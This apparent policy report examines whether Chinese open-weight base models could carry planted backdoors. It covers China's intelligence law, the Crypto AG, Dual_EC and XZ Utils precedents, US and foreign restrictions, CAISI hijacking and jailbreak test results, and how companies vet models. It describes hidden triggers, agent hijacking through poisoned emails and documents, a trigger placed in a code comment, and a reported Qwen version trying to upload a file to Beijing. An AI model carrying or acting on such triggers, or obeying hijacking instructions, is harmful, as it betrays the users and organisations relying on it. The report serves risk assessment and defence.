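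Chinese organisations also use these weights. *Red Lines* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security, cites research on DeepSeek's use in China's military and police systems. A backdoor in the public weights would expose those users too, unless the state gave them a clean version or chose a trigger that only foreigners would encounter. Hu and colleagues tested a file-path trigger, which shows that a trigger can be tied to one company's machines. Domestic use therefore makes an indiscriminate backdoor unlikely, but a narrowly targeted one only somewhat less likely.

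Spies also have easier methods than planting a backdoor. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, notes that a single request to DeepSeek's V3 through its hosted interface can contain up to 100,000 words of a customer's material. A state that can read such requests can collect that material without a backdoor. It may not need one to hijack an agent either. CNAS reports, from a US government evaluation, that agents built on DeepSeek were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. Anyone who knows of such a weakness can exploit it with a hostile web page or email, and the developer can truthfully deny having planted anything.

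Those methods work least well against organisations that run the weights on isolated machines and filter what goes in. A backdoor would be most valuable against them, but the isolation also makes it harder to deliver the trigger and get anything back.

Some targets might justify the effort. Homeland Security News Wire reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model when it launched, is built on DeepSeek V3, and that Singapore's national model, Sea-Lion, is built on Qwen. An attacker couldn't have known in advance which base models these projects would choose, but could have planted a backdoor in several releases and waited. But fine-tuning may weaken the backdoor, and Chinese labs release a new generation every few months, so the attacker would have to keep planting it. Each new release would add permanent evidence of the backdoor, and possibly more staff who knew about it.

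### What China's intelligence law requires

Fedasiuk and others argue that a Chinese company's own incentives matter less than its legal duties. Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep its secrets. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand that help, and Article 10 covers their work at home and abroad. Under Article 28, anyone who obstructs them faces workplace discipline, a warning or up to 15 days' detention, and prosecution if the obstruction is a crime.

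The law doesn't mention altering products, and it leaves open whether a company that refused to alter one would be obstructing intelligence work. It also requires respect for the lawful rights of individuals and organisations (Article 8), forbids agencies to exceed their powers (Article 19), and lets anyone report or sue agencies that do (Article 27).

Lawyers and analysts dispute how far these duties reach. Tanner (2017), in the Lawfare article *Beijing’s New National Intelligence Law*, called the obligations "ill-defined and open-ended" and saw signs that the drafters wanted to shift them from defending against spying towards actively helping with it. He also points out that earlier statutes, chiefly the Counterespionage Law, already allowed officials to enter restricted premises, examine records and requisition equipment. A paper on the Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law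 and the country’s future intelligence competitions* page likewise describes the law as codifying existing practice, though with significant new principles. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, adds that China's related security laws define national security broadly and that several can apply outside the country.

The best-known test of the narrow reading involved Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. In 2018 Huawei gave American regulators an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, which concluded that Chinese law did not empower the government to make companies plant backdoors. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, replied in 2019 that the wording mattered less than whether the law would restrain the state. Clarke's point is stronger, because Articles 8, 19 and 27 help a company only if it can rely on them against a security agency. But by the same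 argument, Article 7 adds little to the danger, since a government that the law does not restrain could compel help without it. The government's power to compel a backdoor is also not evidence that it has ordered one.

A backdoor would probably stay secret longer at a Chinese company. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* finds that many Chinese labs withhold details of internal safety tests and have no whistleblower policy. An engineer who objected to a backdoor would therefore have fewer safe ways to tell anyone. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, also took down its public list of software vulnerabilities and now says future findings will appear in state databases.

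The NSA, CISA and FBI have also accused six Chinese developers of copying the abilities of American companies' models in violation of their terms of use, "likely with Chinese government awareness" (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). If this is true, these developers are willing to break rules to improve their products. That doesn't mean they would sabotage those products, since doing so would put their business at risk.

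### Insiders and intruders

Most of these arguments assume that the developer's managers decide whether to plant a backdoor. An employee working for an outside party doesn't share the managers' fear of losing customers, and benefits from the company's reputation because buyers who trust the company will accept the altered weights. The employee may need to add only a few dozen training examples. An intruder also benefits from that trust but must first gain the ability to change training data or stored weights, which is harder than stealing a copy.

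In testimony to the congressional commission on China, Lohn (2026) described American AI developers as relative newcomers with little experience as targets of sophisticated espionage. He was discussing theft, and a weakness that lets a spy read a model's weights will not always let the spy change them. But a company that has trouble preventing theft should not assume that it can prevent tampering.

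An insider or intruder trying to plant a backdoor, unlike the developer's management, may not control later training or choose which version the company releases. Colleagues may also notice odd data.

### Crypto AG, Dual_EC and XZ Utils

Three earlier backdoors in encryption and ordinary software give some evidence about who plants them and how they are exposed. The public record in those fields is much longer than it is for base models.

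In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments, and rigged its machines so that they could read the customers' messages. More than 120 countries bought the machines. Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman in 1992, and newspapers published suspicions, but many governments kept buying. The German service left in the 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018. Greg Miller of the *Washington Post*, working with German and Swiss broadcasters, revealed the full story in 2020. The risk of commercial ruin did not deter Crypto AG from rigging its machines because the intelligence services owned the company.

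Dual_EC is a method for generating the random numbers that encryption needs. The US standards agency NIST adopted it in 2006 with two fixed points on a curve, *P* and *Q*, which the National Security Agency had supplied. If *s* is the generator's secret state, its next output comes from the point *sQ* and its next state from *sP*. Anyone who knows a number *e* with *P* = *eQ* can compute

*e*(*sQ*) = *s*(*eQ*) = *sP*,

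and so get from a visible output to the next secret state, and predict everything after it. The generator drops 16 bits of each output, which leaves only about 65,000 possibilities to try. Without *e*, the calculation is infeasible.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in 2007, a year after the standard appeared. They could prove that a backdoor was possible but not that anyone held *e*. In 2013, press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden strengthened the suspicion, and NIST then withdrew the method. Reuters reported that the security company RSA had received $10 million to make Dual_EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly adding a backdoor and stayed in business.

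Dual_EC also weakens the argument from home use. The NSA supplied the points even though NIST's standards are for the US government's own computers, perhaps because it expected that nobody else could find *e*. But an attacker can exploit Dual_EC without finding *e*, by replacing *Q*. The network equipment maker Juniper used Dual_EC with its own value of *Q* in a firewall product, and in 2012 an intruder replaced that value. The intruder, or whoever had chosen the new value, could then read traffic that the firewalls were supposed to protect.

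The XZ Utils backdoor is the best precedent for someone patiently infiltrating a project whose leader has done nothing wrong. XZ Utils is a free data-compression tool included in most versions of Linux. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to it, won the maintainer's trust, and gained the authority to publish releases. In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on many Linux servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor about five weeks later while investigating logins that took half a second too long. By then it had reached mainly test versions of Linux. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

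In some respects, a backdoor in a model's weights is easier to hide than these earlier backdoors. Once Freund had noticed the delay, he and others could read the code and show what it was for. Weights contain no readable instructions, and a backdoor in them causes no delay because it adds no calculation. Outsiders could also examine the single equation that Dual_EC reduced to, but a language model has no such equation.

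A backdoor in a base model is in some ways harder to use than the one in Crypto AG's cipher machines. Crypto AG's owners could intercept encrypted messages without sending anything to the machine, whereas someone exploiting a model has to deliver a trigger and get a result back, and both steps can leave records. The cipher machines also stayed in service for years and worked the same way every time, while downstream developers retrain and replace their models. Crypto AG's owners could sell weaker machines to chosen countries, but everyone who downloads an open model gets the same file.

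The two older cases show that governments will corrupt a trusted product when they expect a large intelligence gain. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because nobody knows how many other products governments considered corrupting but left alone, or corrupted without anyone finding out.

### American and European developers

Western intelligence services were behind the first of these precedents and probably the second. Crypto AG was based in neutral Switzerland. A buyer in Brazil or India therefore has reason to ask the same questions about an American or European model. An American company has less reason to fear a backdoor from its own government, because that government has other ways to get its data, but it faces the same danger from insiders and foreign intruders.

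Law is the clearest difference between the countries. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software that would help unlock a suspect's iPhone. Apple publicly refused and contested the order, and the FBI dropped the case after getting into the phone another way. A Chinese developer would find it much harder to fight a security agency in public. But democratic governments can also issue secret orders. In early 2025 the press reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, under a law that forbids companies to disclose such orders. Apple then withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users. Both cases involved access to stored data, and neither establishes that a court would let a government order changes to a model's weights.

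Public scrutiny is also stronger in the United States, though it depends partly on what companies choose to disclose. Colville notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed security incidents involving their agents even though no comprehensive federal law required them to.

How a company supplies its model can matter more than where the company is based. A backdoor in open weights would leave permanent public evidence, which is one of the better reasons to trust a Chinese open-weight model. Many of the strongest American models are available only through the developer's servers, so their customers don't have this protection.

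### Where experts disagree

Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser now at the American Enterprise Institute, makes one of the fuller cases for concern, arguing that companies subject to the intelligence law could pass on deliberately engineered backdoors and that no certification can guarantee their absence. He is right about certification. He also calls the threat "not a theoretical problem" and cites as evidence 352,000 suspicious files that the company Protect AI found in models on Hugging Face. Those files are a real danger, but they are very weak evidence of what established developers train into their weights.

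CNAS also considers Chinese models a serious threat and attributes the greatest risks to a party-state that tolerates no independent centres of power. But its argument doesn't depend on sabotage, because it expects widespread adoption to create dependence and security weaknesses "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger".

The House committees warned that ordinary evaluations might miss problems in Chinese models. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, calls this warning "a bit handwavy" and supposes that it is true of any AI system. That is a fair point about detection, but it leaves out differences in motive and legal power. The committees' report also has a classified annex, so its public part may not contain everything they know.

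People in industry tend to give less weight to origin. In ITPro's *Should businesses consider using Chinese AI models?*, Assaf Morag of the security company Flare says the largest risks are in data handling, suppliers and operations, "not necessarily the model weights themselves", and wants the same checks on models from China, the United States and Europe. Oliver Simonnet of CultureAI is more cautious and says uncertainty about training data remains a problem. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that run Chinese open models, says security "misconceptions" about these models shouldn't put companies off.

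### Actors and aims

The likelihood of a backdoor depends on who would plant it and why, and these differences matter more than an average for "China" or "the developer" as a whole. The table ranks combinations of actor and aim relative to one another. The ranking is a judgement based on the incentives and precedents above, and even the top-ranked combination may be rare.

| Actor | Aim | For | Against | Plausibility compared with the others |
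|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers acting for the company | Steal from customers or sabotage them | The computing is cheap | The company risks its whole business, and its hosted service may already supply useful data | Lowest |
| A state working through managers | Steal from most users | Many users in many countries | Frequent use would expose it, and hosted services collect data more easily | Low |
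| A state working through managers | Disrupt users in a war or crisis | It needs to work only once, when later exposure matters less | Users may have retrained, replaced or isolated the model by then | Moderate |
| A state working through managers | Get into a few valuable targets | Legal power, secrecy and rare use; Crypto AG is a partial precedent | Uncertain survival, lasting evidence, and damage to the state's own plans for its models | Higher where companies can't resist the state |
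| An insider or intruder working for a state | Get into a few valuable targets | The company's incentives don't restrain the attacker; XZ Utils is a precedent | The attacker must get access, avoid colleagues and survive later training | Higher, and possible at developers in any country |
| An insider or intruder working for criminals | Steal money or credentials | The company's reputation brings victims | Ordinary malware and fraud are quicker and pay sooner | Low to moderate |

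The two combinations near the top involve rare use against selected victims. Most companies would never encounter the trigger, but a defence ministry, a central bank or a maker of widely used software has more reason to worry.

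## Government restrictions on foreign base models

Governments can rarely show that a particular model contains a backdoor, so they restrict foreign models on other grounds. Officials worry that prompts will reach a foreign intelligence service, that attackers will take control of poorly secured agents, that models will repeat another state's propaganda, and that whole industries will come to depend on a rival. They also worry about hidden behaviour in the weights, but have published less evidence for this than for their other concerns.

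Government restrictions differ in what they cover. An app ban blocks a developer's hosted service. A ban on weights would forbid people to download the model or run it anywhere. A procurement rule limits what a government and its contractors may buy or use, and a disclosure rule permits the model but requires documentation. A company that runs a fine-tuned model on its own machines may be subject to only some of these restrictions.

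### CAISI's evaluations

The most detailed official tests of Chinese models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's, which is known as agent hijacking. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. When testers used a common jailbreak (a technique for getting around refusals), R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

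Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the results showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's later work doesn't support such a broad conclusion. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that none of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on that Chinese model. The attacks hid instructions for four malicious tasks in emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI also ran an automated search for attacks tailored to each model, though on only one task. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models but not for as long as the closed American ones. A buyer therefore can't infer poor resistance to hijacking from a model's country of origin.

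GLM-5.2 did worse on some other tests. It refused most openly malicious hacking questions, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit. This matters more to a company that offers the model to the public, and to anyone an attacker might target with it, than to a company that uses the model to sort invoices.

CAISI's November 2025 evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking covered only capability, censorship and adoption. CAISI found that the model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, but 7% when asked in English. A tester who used only English would have missed most of the bias. Testers can miss hidden triggers in the same way, but a trigger is harder to guess than the need to test in another language.

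None of these three publications describes a test for backdoors. The hijacking tests come closest, but they measure whether an outsider can mislead the model with instructions it should ignore. A list of public attacks is unlikely to include a secret trigger, and a search for new attacks is unlikely to find one. CAISI also tested the models as their developers released them. Since fine-tuning can weaken safety training, a good score for GLM-5.2 may not hold for a model fine-tuned from it.

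### App bans

The first restrictions came within weeks of R1's release in January 2025, and most concerned DeepSeek's hosted service. NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems* reports that the Pentagon's information systems agency began blocking access on 28 January, and that the Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department barred DeepSeek from government devices. Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' personal data. In February, South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked the service on their computers over fears about data collection, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

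Blocking a website or app does not affect weights that an organisation has already downloaded, or a derivative that another company hosts. This limited scope is sensible if the concern is data transfer.

Some American states used broader wording. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes a Virginia order that forbids state employees to download or use "DeepSeek's AI" on state devices. The order also covers contractors using state equipment and anyone on the state's wireless networks. Read literally, it applies to a copy of R1 that runs on a state laptop without connecting to China. It is unclear whether a fine-tuned DeepSeek model released under another company's name still counts as "DeepSeek's AI."

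### The federal order against DeepSeek

The US Department of Homeland Security went further in an order that took effect on 24 July 2026 and became public in October. It requires federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove any they have. It also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", so an American supplier can't avoid the order by fine-tuning DeepSeek's weights and hosting the result in the United States. The order does not restrict private companies or individuals outside government work.

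Contractors whose contracts contain the relevant clauses must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they or their subcontractors supplied banned products to the government or used them while doing the work, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). A contractor that finds a banned product has three business days to report it. Agencies can ask for exceptions, but ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) gives the deadline for requests as 60 days after the order was issued. That would have been 22 September, four weeks before the Federal Register published the order.

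The department's reasons apply more to DeepSeek's hosted service than to its weights. According to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), the department cited DeepSeek's servers in China, the Chinese government's legal access to them, the personal data DeepSeek collects when users open accounts, and the risk that officials would type sensitive material into prompts. None of these concerns applies to an agency that runs the weights on its own computers. The department also warned that the models themselves might contain malware or other vulnerabilities, but the research it cited found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, which are not evidence about the weights.

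The order also names only one Chinese developer, DeepSeek, as CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* points out. Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai are subject to the same intelligence law, so an agency could comply by replacing DeepSeek with Alibaba's Qwen and still face the same legal risk.

The Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence issued separate orders for their own systems. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) says that neither order explains its reasons and that the civilian order is broader, because it covers products developed using DeepSeek implementations. A fine-tuned derivative that the Department of Agriculture must remove may therefore fall outside the military's order. If the concern is a targeted backdoor, the defence and intelligence orders should be the broader ones, since those agencies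 are the most likely targets.

### Bills in Congress

Pending bills would change this coverage in different ways. Senate bill S. 765, *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies* (Congress Docket), would have agencies remove the DeepSeek application and any successor application or service from High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind DeepSeek. That definition probably leaves out a DeepSeek model that another company has fine-tuned, and it might not even cover the model weights alone.

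The broader No Adversarial AI Act would ban "all foreign adversary AI models" from federal systems, according to its sponsor John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's China committee (House Select Committee on the CCP, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026). That would end the inconsistency of banning DeepSeek while permitting Qwen. The Act's effect on derivatives would depend on whether the government treats an American company that fine-tunes Qwen as the developer of a new model.

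Both bills concern government use. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 comes closest to a general ban on weights. It would prohibit imports of AI technology developed in China, which could plausibly include downloading Chinese weights, even for a student at home. In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that additions to the Commerce Department's Entity List were almost certain. Such additions would not ban downloads, because the list restricts what Americans may export to a company and doesn't forbid them to use its published weights. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was already on the list when it released GLM-5.2.

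### The House report of November 2026

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee made the fullest official argument for wider restrictions in their joint report of 20 November 2026. They had spent seven months receiving classified briefings and reviewing company documents, including some from Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker.

Their evidence of widespread use is good. Uren highlights one of their figures, from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. In August 2026, 60% of the American requests it handled, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Total use is harder to measure because a company that runs a model privately leaves no record with OpenRouter.

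The committees' public evidence on security is weaker. They found that Chinese models' behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect", but Yeni Şafak reports that they did not establish that the three companies' use of Chinese models had led to any cyberattack or leak of sensitive data. Their most concrete examples are about attackers misusing the models. They describe a series of breaches at South Korean banks in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. They also warn that anyone can remove the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. These are serious problems, but forbidding an American agency to use a model does not prevent criminals from downloading it.

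The committees rely most heavily on a comparison with Huawei. Congress first heard warnings about Huawei's network equipment in 2012, small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap, and the government later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees argue that models will be even harder to remove because nobody can see where the derivatives have gone. They are right that derivatives are hard to trace, but replacing a model is probably easier than replacing network equipment. The committees themselves expect it to take months of work, and a company that changes models with each new release already does some of that work routinely. The comparison fits best where a model is part of a product that seldom changes, such as power plant control software.

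The report makes 12 recommendations, and Congress has not yet enacted any of them. The committees want to prohibit Chinese-developed models in all federal systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them. For disclosure, they propose a standard for identifying where a model came from and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models in a product. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees also want systematic testing of Chinese models. They also propose a national programme to build American open-weight models, with public computing power and, as Mint reports, "lawful access" to leading American models for training.

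### Objections to rules based on origin

Uren's complaint that the security findings are "handwavy" matters for the proposed bans. If ordinary tests might miss the danger, no test result could count in a model's favour, and the argument for a ban would be the same whatever the evidence showed. The committees can still argue from China's legal powers and motives, but that argument supports restrictions for likely espionage targets much better than for every federal contractor. Uren thinks the greater danger is that American developers fail to compete, and he prefers the proposal to build an alternative. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, quoted by Smalley, shares that worry but defends the report. He expects companies to ignore security whenever a cheaper model is available.

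An August 2026 article in Just Security calls for the government to build an evidence base first, and rejects both a ban and inaction. It also calls for Washington to "degrade" Chinese developers. CNAS (2026) summarises the article, including a CAISI result in which one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams. That result shows that official testing can establish a lot about behaviour that anyone can prompt. Testing for backdoors would need different methods, and the government would have to publish their error rates before a clean result could be reassuring.

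Other critics object to treating open weights as the problem. In an industry letter, Microsoft (2026) argues that open weights let organisations control their own data, examine a model and choose where to run it. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* calls the instinct to view open development as inherently risky "completely backwards". Both arguments are sound on inspection and data control, but neither addresses the worry about a hidden trigger.

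Samm Sacks argues that who operates the server matters more than where the model comes from. This is a good objection to the department's stated reasons for the DeepSeek order. It also applies to an argument in War on the Rocks that Chinese open-weight models will pose greater risks than TikTok because users share code and business plans with them, since users send that data to an outside operator only when they use hosted versions. But Sacks's view does not hold for hijacking. In its GLM-5.2 evaluation, CAISI downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers, and several were still easier to hijack than the American models. A rule that required only domestic hosting would address the data transfer but not the vulnerability to hijacking.

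### Other governments

China regulates base models by approving the services built on them. Under its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the mainland public may have to pass a security assessment and register. The review covers political content as well as safety. In 2024 a Chinese standards committee also told such companies to build only on base models that the authorities had registered, which would have ruled out a public chatbot fine-tuned from an unregistered American model. The measures exempt organisations that don't serve the public, so a factory in Shenzhen could fine-tune Llama for its own engineers. Beijing has also considered restricting exports of Chinese models. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control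 of weights once they publish them, so new limits could affect only future releases.

Japan, a US ally, has helped pay for models built on Chinese ones, including Rakuten AI 3.0, which Rakuten developed using DeepSeek's weights. The model had support from GENIAC, a programme through which Japan's economy ministry subsidises computing for domestic AI developers. Under the US procurement rule, a product based on the model would apparently be ineligible for sale to a civilian agency because of its DeepSeek origin.

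South Korea was stricter when public money was involved. In January 2026 its science ministry dropped Naver Cloud from a state competition to develop a national model, after finding that Naver's entry used part of Alibaba's Qwen to process images. The ministry was testing for technical independence and wanted a model that Korean developers had trained themselves. It did not accuse Alibaba of planting anything in Qwen.

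The European Union relies mainly on disclosure. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including open-weight models and models that foreign developers offer in Europe, to publish a summary of the training data. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on these duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used in the original training. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. The summary describes sources in broad terms, so nobody could search it for poisoned documents.

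Governments outside the United States have another reason to tolerate foreign open weights, which is that nobody can withdraw weights they have already downloaded. A country that depends on American servers can suddenly lose access to a model. R Street reports, for example, that the US Commerce Department shut off access to two of Anthropic's hosted models worldwide in June 2026 over concerns about cyber risk.

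| Measure | Kind of rule | Original weights run locally | Another company's fine-tuned derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean ministries' block, 2025 | App ban | Not covered | Not covered |
| Virginia's order, 2025 | Ban on state devices and networks | Covered, on a literal reading | Unclear |
| Homeland Security order on DeepSeek, 2026 | Procurement and removal | Covered in civilian agencies and relevant contract work | Covered |
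| Department of War and intelligence orders, 2026 | Procurement and removal | DeepSeek's products covered | Less clear, because the wording is narrower |
| S. 765 (bill) | Removal from agencies | Unclear | Probably not covered |
| No Adversarial AI Act (bill) | Ban in federal systems | Covered for all foreign adversaries | Depends on who counts as the developer |
| Hawley's import bill | Ban on weights | Probably covered | Unclear |
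| EU AI Act | Disclosure | The original developer has the duties | The modifier has duties only above the computing threshold |
| China's interim measures | Approval of public services | Covered if it serves the mainland public | Same |

### Enforcing a rule on derivatives

A rule that covers derivatives is hard to apply because a model can pass through several companies. One company may quantise Qwen, another may fine-tune the quantised copy, and a third may sell access to the result under its own brand. A contractor that buys from the third company knows only what that company discloses, and the company may know little more itself. Qwen alone has well over 100,000 public derivatives, so an agency could not trace the history of every one itself.

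An investigator who has a model's weights can often tell whether it was fine-tuned from a suspected base model by computing the cosine similarity between each pair of matching weight matrices. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a derivative scores close to 1 against its true base. Two unrelated matrices with 4,096 rows and columns would typically score within about 1/4,096 of zero. Someone who wants to hide the connection can reorder the units inside each layer and rearrange the next layer to match. The model then gives the same answers, but the comparison fails until the investigator works out the new order. If the supplier offers only a hosted service, the investigator has no weights to compare.

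Restrictions are even harder to apply to distilled models. A developer can train an American base model on answers from DeepSeek's R1, and the result inherits some of R1's behaviour without containing any of its weights. The phrase "developed using DeepSeek implementations" may well cover such a model, but comparing its weights with R1's would not reveal the connection. Taken literally, the phrase could even cover ordinary software that a programmer wrote with DeepSeek's help.

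The proposed bill of materials would help honest suppliers answer these questions. For example, it could record that Cursor's Composer 2 came from Kimi K2.5. A false entry would give the government grounds to act against the supplier. An agency still could not verify the entries unless the supplier also let it examine the weights and training records.

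## How companies vet and manage third-party base models

A company that can't prove that a base model is clean can still manage it like any other third-party component, by checking where it came from, testing it on real work, limiting what it can access and preparing to replace it. The House committees' November 2026 investigation shows how three large users of Chinese models do this.

### Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere

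According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The committees accept that this makes customers' data much less likely to go directly to China.

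Any risk from the weights themselves depends on what the model is used for. A bad summary could mislead support staff. The assistant is more exposed because any guest or host can send it prompts. If Airbnb fine-tuned it on past customer conversations, the assistant would meet the conditions for the data-extraction attack that Zhang and colleagues demonstrated.

DoorDash uses many more models. Its engineers have downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and it has approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. That threshold is a poor guide to risk, because a small model that handles a few hundred requests a month could fall below it and still have credentials for the payments system.

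DoorDash, as quoted by Uren, says it checks model files against cryptographic hashes, allows only secure file formats, and treats "model inputs, outputs, and proposed actions as untrusted". Only the distrust of outputs and actions helps against a backdoor that the original developer planted, because it adds a check between the model's answer and any action. How much it helps depends on those checks, which DoorDash describes only as "overlapping guardrails".

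DoorDash also divides work between models. According to ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test*, co-founder Andy Fang wrote in July 2026 that the company's AI code reviewer sends lower-level work to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and harder tasks to Anthropic's Fable 5. This probably saves money, but easy tasks can still be risky. For example, a two-line change to a login page is easy to review but could let an intruder in. If Kimi K2.6 had a backdoor, someone submitting code could put the trigger in a comment to get a bad change approved.

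Anysphere's main failure was in disclosure. *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026) reports the committees' finding that the Chinese base of Composer 2, Cursor's flagship model, became public only after an outside developer identified it. Anysphere's technical report names Kimi K2.5 as the starting point. Anysphere knew which weights it had started from, but customers who signed up before the discovery did not. A company with a rule against Chinese models could have unknowingly broken it by paying for Cursor, an American product.

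### One adoption decision from start to finish

Suppose a bank wants a model to summarise the documents that businesses submit with loan applications. It plans to fine-tune an open-weight base model on its own past summaries and run the result on its own servers. The table lists the steps in order.

| Step | Main risk it reduces | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Establish lineage | An unknown ancestor or an altered copy | A list of every parent model and its publisher |
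| Check licence and developer | Breach of terms, or reliance on a supplier that a government restricts | A dated copy of the licence and notes on the developer |
| Verify files | Malware, or a file that someone swapped after publication | The file's hash, source and format |
| Evaluate for the intended use | Accidental flaws and frequent misbehaviour | The test set, the scores and a pass mark chosen in advance |
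| Fine-tune, after removing sensitive records | Poor results on the bank's own documents, and leaks of customer data | The data, code and settings, with hashes of the starting and finished models |
| Test again | Damage from fine-tuning, or behaviour that fine-tuning activated | A second set of scores on the same tests |
| Set permissions | Theft or sabotage by a model that misbehaves | A list of the data, tools and network addresses the model can reach |
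| Monitor | Rare failures that testing missed | Logs, reviews of sampled answers and incident reports |
| Keep a replacement ready | A long outage, or pressure to keep using a suspect model | Test results for the alternative and the date of the last trial switch |

The lineage should cover every adapter, merge and quantised copy between the original weights and the file the bank downloads, as well as any model whose answers were used as training data. Hugging Face model pages often list a parent model, but the uploader supplies that information. If the bank has the weights of both models, it can compare them to check the claim. If it buys a closed product such as Composer 2, it has to rely mainly on what the supplier discloses.

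Good lineage records also help companies answer officials' questions. ComplexDiscovery reports that the House committees asked DoorDash about every model from a Chinese developer that it had evaluated or used since January 2025, even in testing. The Trump administration is considering a rule that would make American companies publicly disclose their use of Chinese models, according to Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk*.

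A licence that looks permissive can still contain conditions. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 requires any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee report that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A company should keep a copy of the licence for the exact version it downloads, because the next version may have different terms. It should also find out who owns the developer, whether any government restricts dealings with it, and how it has handled past security reports.

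To verify the files, the bank gets the hash from the developer's own account, accepts only formats such as safetensors, and refuses to run code from the repository. It then puts the verified copy in an internal store that all its teams must use, and includes the hash in every later record. Otherwise nobody can be sure that a good test result applies to the file in use.

Public benchmarks are a poor guide to how well a model summarises loan documents, so the bank needs its own test. If experts check 600 summaries and find no serious errors, the true error rate is below about 0.5% (3/600) with 95% confidence. If the bank produces 50,000 summaries a year, up to 250 could still contain serious errors. This limit applies only to documents like those in the test, so it gives no assurance about a document that contains a trigger. A scanner may catch some fixed triggers. The bank can also change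 only the date, the borrower's name or the borrower's country in a document and see whether the summary gets worse.

After fine-tuning, the bank repeats the tests on the exact version it will run. Comparing the two sets of scores shows whether an error was already in the base model or came from the bank's fine-tuning.

Once the model is in use, the bank needs to check the model's answers and follow news about its base model. When Cohere reported that a version of Qwen had tried to upload a file to Beijing, a company with a good inventory could look up which of its systems used that model instead of having to ask every team. The bank should also keep the original weights and, as far as its privacy rules allow, its logs. If investigators later publish a trigger, the bank can search old loan files for it and run any matches through the model again.

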